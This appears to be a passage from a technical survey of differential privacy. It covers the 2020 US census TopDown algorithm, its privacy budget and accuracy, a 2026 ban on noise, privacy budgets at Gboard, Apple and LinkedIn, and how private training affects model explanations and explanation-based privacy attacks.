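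Adding noise only to block counts would have made the totals for larger areas very inaccurate because, as *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains, the error grows as more blocks are added together. The noise in one block's total has a standard deviation of about 49 people, so the total for a county of 2,500 blocks would be off by about 2,450. The Census Bureau's TopDown algorithm therefore measures the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks separately, adding noise to each measurement. Under the published settings, the noise in a county's total is only about two people.

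The algorithm then works down from the nation, adjusting the counts at each level so that they are non-negative whole numbers that add up to the counts at the level above. It keeps some figures exact, including each state's population, and the formal guarantee doesn't cover what those figures reveal.

The budget of ε = 19.61 looks very weak, partly because of how the Bureau calculated it. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) states the budget as ρ, which for Gaussian noise equals μ²/2. The total was 2.63, with 2.56 for people and 0.07 for housing units. For public summaries, the Bureau converted the two parts to ε separately and added the results. Converting the total directly gives μ = 2.29, or ε of about 16.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Gomez and colleagues found that μ describes this algorithm very well. At μ = 2.29, an attacker choosing between two versions of a person's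 record could detect the true one up to 49% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate.

Some facts about a person had much better protection. Suppose an attacker knows everything about Alice except which of two neighbouring blocks she lives in. If both blocks are in the same group, only the block-level measurements can help the attacker tell which one is hers, and the Bureau allocated 4% of the budget for people to those. This gives μ = 0.45 and a detection rate of at most 3%. A test version from April 2021 had less than half the total budget but allocated about half of it to the block level, so μ would have been 1.03 for the same attacker.

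### How accurate were the counts?

The Bureau designed the method around redistricting. For areas of 500 people or more, it aimed to keep the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population within 5 percentage points of the enumerated share at least 95% of the time. In tests on 2010 data, towns and similar areas met this standard if they had at least about 200 people, and groups of blocks did if they had at least about 450. The data also met it for congressional and state legislative districts, and for all 73 examples that the Justice Department supplied.

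*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) was the first independent evaluation of the errors. It was possible because the 2010 census had used a different method, swapping, which exchanged similar households between blocks. Swapping left each block's total population unchanged, so the error in a TopDown total is exactly its difference from the published 2010 total.

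The average error in a block's population was 39.1 people before the adjustments and 4.9 after them. The median inhabited block has only 23 people, so the final error is still large for many blocks. But the census also misses people and counts others twice, and the Bureau estimates that these mistakes cause an average error of about 5.5 people per block. Kenny and colleagues calculate that TopDown increased the variance of block totals by about 75%. Larger areas had much smaller errors relative to their population.

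For racial and ethnic groups, the errors were about as large as with swapping. Before the adjustments, the counts of Hispanic and multiracial people were especially noisy, because each is a sum of many separate noisy counts. The adjustments removed most of this noise but introduced a small bias. Small blocks gained two or three people on average, and large blocks lost some. When the Bureau ran the algorithm twice on the same data, many areas had similar errors both times, so researchers can't treat the errors as purely random.

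An earlier critique, *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021), reports a more serious problem: the noise shifted population counts from racially mixed areas to more uniform ones. It also questions the privacy benefit, because a person's race could be predicted from a voter list and the noisy data as accurately as from the list and the original data. That prediction relies on patterns in names and neighbourhoods, which differential privacy isn't designed to hide.

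The Bureau raised the total budget from ρ = 1.095 to 2.63 after consulting data users, and moved much of it from single blocks to tracts and groups of blocks. Kenny and colleagues evaluated the later settings and found that average biases for racial groups were close to zero in most kinds of area. They suggest that the larger budget or changes to the algorithm may explain the improvement. Other ways of dividing the budget might suit other uses. *Census TopDown* (2022) studied a simplified version of the algorithm and found that allocating more of the budget to the lowest geographic levels may give the best accuracy for small areas.

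### The ban on noise and the 2030 census

The Bureau can no longer use this method for new releases. The Department of Commerce oversees the Bureau, and its order of 4 June 2026, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), bans adding random noise to statistics. The Bureau must coarsen its data, for example by rounding counts or merging age groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method. The ban does not affect the published 2020 data. The Bureau plans to release a trial version of the new approach for public comment in mid-2027, before it settles the design for 2030.

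The order followed years of dispute. Alabama's Republican officials sued over the noise in the 2020 data but dropped the case. In 2025, a group co-founded by Stephen Miller, a senior aide to President Trump, brought another lawsuit. The department's spokesperson said "indiscriminate use" of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but gave no examples when NPR asked for them.

John Abowd, the former Census Bureau chief scientist who led the move to differential privacy, says in an NPR report that coarsening will drastically reduce the detail in the 2030 redistricting data (Michigan Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). Asked whether some political mapmakers might find the data unusable, he replied, "I'm pretty sure most would." Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University warns that the Bureau may be unable to publish data for counties with only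 a couple of hundred people. A new administration could revoke the order before 2030, but preparations for the census are already under way.

Five associations of researchers and data users also objected. Their joint statement, the Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. Bureau leaders said in August that no data products were being discontinued, as Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*. But officials also conceded that they would be unable to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

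A fair judgement of the noise compares it with these alternatives. Error statistics include a published count that is off by five people, but not a count that the Bureau never publishes. If the Bureau publishes exact figures, someone can again subtract one overlapping table from another, and the difference can reveal a single household's data. To prevent this, the Bureau has to merge or withhold enough figures, and the smallest communities are likely to lose the most detail.

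### Why ε cannot rank these systems

Companies' published privacy budgets are not directly comparable because the guarantees behind them differ. Liu and colleagues list ε = 4 for Apple's emoji suggestions, a daily ε of 16 for Safari's feature that decides whether to autoplay videos, and 14.4 for LinkedIn's job-market reports. The table compares Apple's figures with those for Gboard and the census.

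| System | Where the noise is added | Privacy unit | Period covered | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard | Google's server | One phone | One training run | 4.5–13.7 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2020 census | Census Bureau | One person or housing unit | One release | 19.61 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Apple emoji suggestions | The phone | One report | One day | 4 | 0 |
| Apple Safari autoplay | The device | One day's reports | One day | 16 | 0 |

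LinkedIn's ε of 14.4 covers an even narrower unit, a single hiring event, according to Damien Desfontaines's list of deployments. A member who changes jobs twice therefore has less protection overall.

Instead of adding Gaussian noise to emoji reports, Apple has the phone turn the emoji into a long row of bits, nearly all of them 0, and flip each bit with a probability of about 12%. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker choosing between two emojis could reach a detection rate of up to 55%, while an attacker guessing whether a phone contributed to the Gboard model with ε = 4.5 could reach only 5%. By this measure, Apple's system gives much weaker protection despite its smaller ε. Apple's limit also resets each day, so a month of daily reports could add up to ε = 120.

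On the other hand, Apple's users don't have to trust Apple with their raw data, whereas Gboard's users have to trust Google's server to add the noise. No single number, including μ, can capture that difference.

Apple hasn't published how much accuracy its emoji counts lose to the noise, and it can't measure the loss directly because it never receives the true data. The flipping probability implies that, with a million reports, the count for each emoji has a standard error of about 425, so Apple can't reliably count an emoji that only a few hundred people use. Liu and colleagues give no figure for the loss at LinkedIn.

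### Costs that accuracy figures leave out

An operator can often recover accuracy by using more computation. In Gboard tests, training with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 gave about the same accuracy as training with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. The noise per phone is the same in both cases, but the second run gives far better privacy and needs 13 times as many phones per round. Training one US English model took 2,800 rounds and at least 18 million updates. Each phone also had to wait two to six days before taking part again, which limits the speed of training.

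Private systems also take longer to build. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes a multi-year effort that combined research with product work. With one automatic method for setting the clipping limit, the German model learned nothing in its first 1,000 rounds. Adding cryptography that hides each phone's update from the server made training noticeably slower.

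The census system had about 78,000 lines of code, not counting tests, and ran on clusters of up to 30 large machines. Its developers expected to need about 90 terabytes of random data. Choosing how to split the privacy budget took about five months of experiments, all on 2010 data, because tuning on the 2020 records would have leaked information about them.

A fixed privacy budget also limits how much people can ask. LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API, a service that tells marketers what groups of members are reading, tracks how much budget each analyst has used and stops answering their queries for the rest of the period once it runs out. A study of average error would miss this loss because a refused query has no error to measure.

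### Which losses get reported

The noise caused small losses of accuracy in most uses of Gboard and the census, but both operators put accuracy first and adjusted the privacy to fit. Xu and colleagues advise developers to find the largest noise multiplier that still meets their accuracy target, then add phones until the privacy is good enough. If that fails, they recommend adding more noise and accepting a less accurate model.

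The Bureau likewise looked for the smallest budget that met its accuracy goals. Its test release of November 2020 had ρ = 0.19, or μ = 0.61. The final budget was 14 times as large in ρ, which allows just over a quarter of the noise if the budget is divided the same way. A small measured loss therefore partly reflects how much privacy the operator was willing to give up.

Failed projects are also missing from the evidence. A company that finds the loss unacceptable will usually keep its old system or drop the feature, and it has little reason to publish the result. Researchers sometimes release a differentially private model that is clearly weaker than ordinary ones, as Google did with VaultGemma, but a product team seldom can. The public registry that Altman and colleagues propose would make launched systems easier to compare, but it would not include abandoned projects.

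## Does the noise make models harder to explain?

People refused a loan or a treatment often want to know why, which a model's accuracy figure does not show. Private training could make the usual explanation methods describe the model incorrectly. Even if they describe it correctly, they might give different reasons than they would for the ordinary model it replaces. A good explanation may also be unsafe to release, because it can reveal something about the people in the training data or the person whose case it explains.

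### What an attribution is

A common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its effect on the result. Suppose a hospital's model computes a patient's risk as

0.05 × age + 0.02 × blood pressure,

and compares everyone with a reference patient aged 50 whose blood pressure is 120. For a 70-year-old with a blood pressure of 150, age adds 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 and blood pressure adds 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. These two attributions add up to the difference in risk between the patients.

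In most models, the effect of one feature depends on the others. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, account for this by switching the features one at a time from the reference values to the patient's and averaging each feature's effect over every possible order. SHAP is a popular method for estimating them. For images, many methods instead use the gradient of the result with respect to each pixel and display it as a heatmap.

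Two models can make the same predictions but have different attributions. If blood pressure in this population rises by exactly 1.5 for each year of age, a model that computes 0.08 × age + 0.9 predicts the same risks as the original but attributes 1.6 to age and nothing to blood pressure. Noise during training could move a model from one of these solutions to the other, as could a different random seed.

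### Can the usual methods explain a private model?

Naidu, Priyanshu and colleagues (2021), in *When Differential Privacy Meets Interpretability*, tested Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that support the predicted class. They used DP-SGD to train a network to tell cats from dogs, then multiplied each image by its heatmap, which left mainly the highlighted regions visible. If the heatmap shows what the model relies on, the model's confidence should hardly fall.

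Without privacy, confidence fell by 2.1% on average. The drop was 5.8% at ε = 10 and 13.3% at ε = 0.5, with δ = 10⁻⁴. Grad-CAM therefore still found regions that the private models used, though less reliably at strict settings. The classifier also became much less accurate as ε fell, with a gap of almost 25% between ε = 5 and ε = 1, so worse heatmaps may not fully explain the larger drops in confidence.

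In *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, Manna and Sett (2024) compare the private model's explanations with the ordinary model's. They distrust tests that mask parts of an image, because the masked image may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Do the explanations match those of the ordinary model?

Manna and Sett collected about 6,000 chest X-rays, divided equally between tuberculosis, pneumonia and healthy lungs. They trained three image networks, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-v2, with and without DP-SGD, always starting from ImageNet weights. The private versions had ε of 0.4, 0.7, 1, 4, 7 and 10, all with δ = 0.001. This δ is about six times 1/n, and so well above the recommended range. With Gaussian noise, ε = 10 corresponds to μ ≈ 2.5 at this δ, compared with 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

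The ordinary networks classified about 96% of test images correctly, and the private ones nearly matched them, except on healthy lungs at small ε. The reported agreement between models exceeded 0.50 in only about 70% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with this accuracy because two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of images.

Manna and Sett compared the two models' heatmaps for images on which both models predicted the same class. They first checked whether each pixel had the same sign in both heatmaps, where the sign shows whether the pixel counted for or against the prediction. They rejected an explanation if more than 15% of the signs differed. They then compared the rankings of the pixels with positive scores using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pixel pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings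 and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Method | What it computes | Sign check | Highest average τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Size of the gradient at each pixel | All passed | At most 0.32 |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies of the image | All passed | At most 0.32 |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse map from a late layer | 30–40% of images failed | At most 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients averaged on a path from a baseline image | Over 45% of signs differed | Excluded |
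| Grad-SHAP | Similar, with several baselines | Over 45% of signs differed | Excluded |

Saliency always passes the sign check because it has no negative scores. For Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, sign disagreement was close to the 50% expected from random signs. A τ of 0.32 means the heatmaps rank about 66% of pixel pairs in the same order. A smaller test on CIFAR-10 gave similar results, with τ below 0.3 throughout.

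Manna and Sett compared the models layer by layer to find where they diverged. They first measured how similarly the two networks represent the test images, using a score called deconfounded CKA. The score compares which images each layer represents similarly, after correcting for how similar the images themselves are. The first layers were nearly identical, with scores of around 0.9 or higher, but similarity declined with depth, falling to about 0.6 in the last layers of DenseNet-121 and between 0.39 and 0.47 in those of EfficientNet-v2.

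The explanation methods use the gradients of the prediction with respect to each layer's activations. Manna and Sett then tested whether the private model's gradients and the ordinary model's were statistically dependent, and in almost every layer they found no dependence. They take this to mean that the gradients are independent, but a test on at most 600 images could miss a weak relationship.

### Is the noise to blame?

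Manna and Sett conclude that private training makes the popular explanation methods unusable, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of the noise. They did not compare two ordinary networks trained from different random seeds. If two such networks also reached a τ of only 0.3, privacy would explain little of the mismatch, whereas a τ of 0.9 would make privacy the likely cause. The private networks also trained for 50 passes over the data and the ordinary ones for 13 to 16, and clipping can change what a network learns even without noise.

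The size of the noise made little visible difference. Similarity between explanations was low at every ε, and the last layers of EfficientNet-v2 had a CKA score of 0.44 at both ε = 0.4 and ε = 10. If noise were the main cause of the low similarity, both measures should have improved as ε rose.

A fuller test would also compare private networks with one another. Private training makes accuracy vary more from run to run, and it might do the same to explanations. Bao and Bindschaedler found that accuracy varied less in pretrained networks, which the X-ray study also used.

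The private model's explanation can differ from the ordinary model's and still be correct. If a hospital uses the private model to make decisions, the explanation should describe that model. The difference matters more if the hospital wants the private model to stand in for the ordinary one, or if doctors treat the heatmap as evidence about the disease.

### Explanations of models for tables

Ezzeddine, Saad and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy for Anomaly Detection*, found that the noise's effect on SHAP values depends heavily on the detection method. They added Laplace or Gaussian noise directly to the training records, then trained two programs that detect unusual records. One, an isolation forest, cuts the data at random and flags records that end up alone after a few cuts. The other, a local outlier factor, flags records in sparser surroundings than their neighbours.

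The study compared SHAP values with and without noise by cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2 for opposite vectors. For the isolation forest, the distance was mostly below 0.25 at ε = 1 or 5, but close to 1 at ε = 0.01. For the local outlier factor, it stayed below 0.2 for most records until ε fell to 0.01, where the average was about 0.3 on the mammography data and lower on the thyroid and bank data.

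The stable explanations are less impressive on the thyroid and bank data, where the local outlier factor was little better than guessing even before anyone added noise, with AUCs of 0.56 and 0.59. The mammography result is more useful because the AUC was 0.74 and barely changed down to ε = 0.1. Some of the isolation forest's feature ranking also survived on the mammography data. Image contrast remained the most important feature at every ε, and the same two features remained the least important.

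Oliveira, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Federated Learning*, trained decision trees to predict a household's energy use from data divided among 20 simulated participants. They used the exponential mechanism, rather than Gaussian noise, to choose each split in a tree at random while favouring the more informative ones. At ε = 0.01, the squared error was only about 1% higher than without privacy. The ranking of features changed, with humidity in one room no longer the most important, and outdoor temperature dropped out of the main reasons for one prediction. Most features still affected predictions in much the same way as before. Oliveira and colleagues describe the changes both as "significant" and as a "minor perturbation".

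These trees are probably less private than the stated ε implies. The published algorithm takes its candidate thresholds from the values in the data. If Alice's home has a reading that nobody else has, a split at that value is possible only when her record is present. The small effect on explanations may therefore be partly due to weak privacy protection.

These studies do not show how private training affects a language model's internal features, which researchers use to explain how the model represents ideas. Manna and Sett describe a related study on medical data, in which Adriano Lucieri and colleagues (2023) tried to detect human concepts in a network's activations. Private training made the detectors less accurate on average and more variable. Researchers could inspect the language model VaultGemma in a similar way because its weights are public, but they would again lack a matching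 model trained without noise for comparison.

### Can anyone release the explanation safely?

Explanations of ordinary models can reveal who was in the training data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviewed 57 studies and found attacks on many kinds of explanation, including some in commercial use. In one test described in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), also giving the attacker counterfactuals (slightly altered inputs that would have changed the model's answer) raised the accuracy of membership inference on brain-wave recordings from 58% to 77%. Unusual records tend to leak most, and *SoK: Taming the Triangle*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, notes that this can put minority groups at higher risk.

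Private training limits this leak. An explanation that uses only the private model and the patient's own data is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss for the people in the training data, however many explanations the hospital produces. The guarantee does not cover other private data the explanation method uses, so if the reference patient in the example is an average of real patients, the hospital has to protect that average separately. Neel Patel and colleagues (2022) developed private explanations for this purpose.

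Private training does not protect the patient who receives the explanation. In the example, someone who knows the formula and sees an attribution of 1.0 for age can calculate that the patient is 50 + 1.0/0.05 = 70 years old. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) describes how to infer inputs to complex models, with tests on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker sends their own queries to learn how inputs relate to Shapley values, then uses another person's explanation to work out that person's inputs. With 100 queries and a set of similar records, the attack reconstructed the inputs to within 10% on average. Without such records, it recovered at least 30% of the inputs, with an average error of 14%.

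Rounding each Shapley value to one of 5, 10 or 20 levels, a simple defence, hardly reduced the accuracy of the attacker with similar records. Dropout, a training technique that can reduce memorisation, made the attack more accurate by smoothing the model. According to *SoK: Privacy Attacks*, Vasisht Duddu and Antoine Boutet inferred race or sex from explanations even after removing those attributes from the data, because other features correlate with them. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the effect of private training on such attacks as "not yet known".

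Luo and colleagues argue that differential privacy cannot solve the problem, because it would make any two people's explanations nearly indistinguishable. Adding noise to a single person's activations raises the same difficulty. Suppose the hospital clips each pair of attributions to length 2, so that any two pairs are at most 4 apart. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ would have to be 2.4. The true attribution for age is 1.0, so the noisy value would have the wrong sign about a third of the time. Their claim is too strong, because an explanation can still be private at a much larger ε, but at common privacy targets it would be nearly useless.

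Fresh noise would also give the same patient a different explanation each time. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) argues that this undermines the claim that explanations show the true reasons for a decision. Repeated answers would also weaken the privacy guarantee, since an attacker could average out the noise. The hospital could avoid both problems by storing the first noisy explanation and reusing it.

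Manna and Sett nevertheless propose noisy heatmaps from an ordinary model. They average each heatmap over blocks of 14 by 14 pixels and add Laplace noise, and the doctors they consulted found some of the results useful at ε = 4 and above. But the guarantee covers only pairs of heatmaps that differ in at most 16 pixels, and two patients' heatmaps usually differ almost everywhere. For heatmaps of 224 by 224 pixels, covering any two patients at ε = 4 would need noise with a scale of about 16,000, on values that run from 0 to 255. The people in the training data also get no guarantee, because the model itself is not private. It is safer to treat an explanation as no less sensitive than the data it explains, and to show it only to people who may see those data.

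### A private model that people can read

Another approach is to train a model that needs no separate explanation method. In *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021) made a private version of the explainable boosting machine. This model learns one curve for each feature and adds up the curves' values to make a prediction. A doctor can see from the curve for age exactly what age contributes to every prediction.

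Training first divides each feature's range into bins and publishes noisy counts of the people in each bin, which takes 10% of the privacy budget. It then goes through the features in turn, 300 times. At each step, the program does the following:

1. Split the feature's range at random into about three groups of bins, without looking at the data.
2. In each group, add up the residuals, the differences between the true labels and the current predictions.
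3. Add Gaussian noise to each sum, and divide by the noisy count for that group.
4. Move the curve a small distance towards the result.

Choosing the splits at random leaves the rest of the budget for the sums. Each person belongs to only one group per step, so one person changes one sum by at most R, the range of the labels. If the noise has a standard deviation of σR, each step has μ = 1/σ. For E passes over K features, the total is

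μ = √(E·K)/σ.

The proof treats the earlier predictions as public, but each prediction also depends on a person's private features. The limit of R is therefore guaranteed only while predictions stay within the range of the labels. Clipping the residuals would enforce the limit.

One of the datasets had 14,199 patients and 46 features, so training took 13,800 steps. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ is about 500, but each sum covers about 3,800 people, so the noise in the average is only about 0.13R. The learning rate of 0.01 reduces this to 0.0013R per step.

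The table shows the AUC for four classification tasks at δ = 10⁻⁶. The last column is for a private version of ordinary boosted trees.

| Task | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | No privacy | Boosted trees, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.923 | 0.734 |
| Card fraud | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.965 | 0.465 |
| Hospital patients | 0.793 | 0.818 | 0.835 | 0.847 | 0.567 |
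| Customers leaving a phone company | 0.829 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.848 | 0.716 |

Nori and colleagues state that the loss at ε = 0.5 is at most 0.05, but for hospital patients it is 0.054. Their comparisons with other methods may make the new model look better than it is, because they left every method at its default or recommended settings. Logistic regression, for example, scored only 0.60 on the income task even without privacy.

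Models that predict numbers lost more accuracy. For Californian house prices, the typical error rose from about $52,000 without privacy to $80,000 at ε = 0.5, and was still $73,000 at ε = 8. Since loosening the privacy budget helped so little, much of the loss probably comes from other changes to the training, such as the random splits.

The noise is visible in the curves. At ε = 1, the hospital model predicted a considerably lower risk of dying for 80-year-olds than for people of 77 or 82, which is almost certainly an error. The same error could go unnoticed in a deep network, but here a doctor who notices the dip can flatten it by hand, or a program can adjust the whole curve so that risk never falls with age. Both corrections are post-processing, so they don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

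At ε = 4, the noise made some curves smoother and easier to read, but Nori and colleagues warn that too much smoothing can hide real patterns. Readable curves also make it easier to infer a person's data from their explanation. If a patient's report shows how much age added to their risk, anyone with the published curve can look up which ages match.
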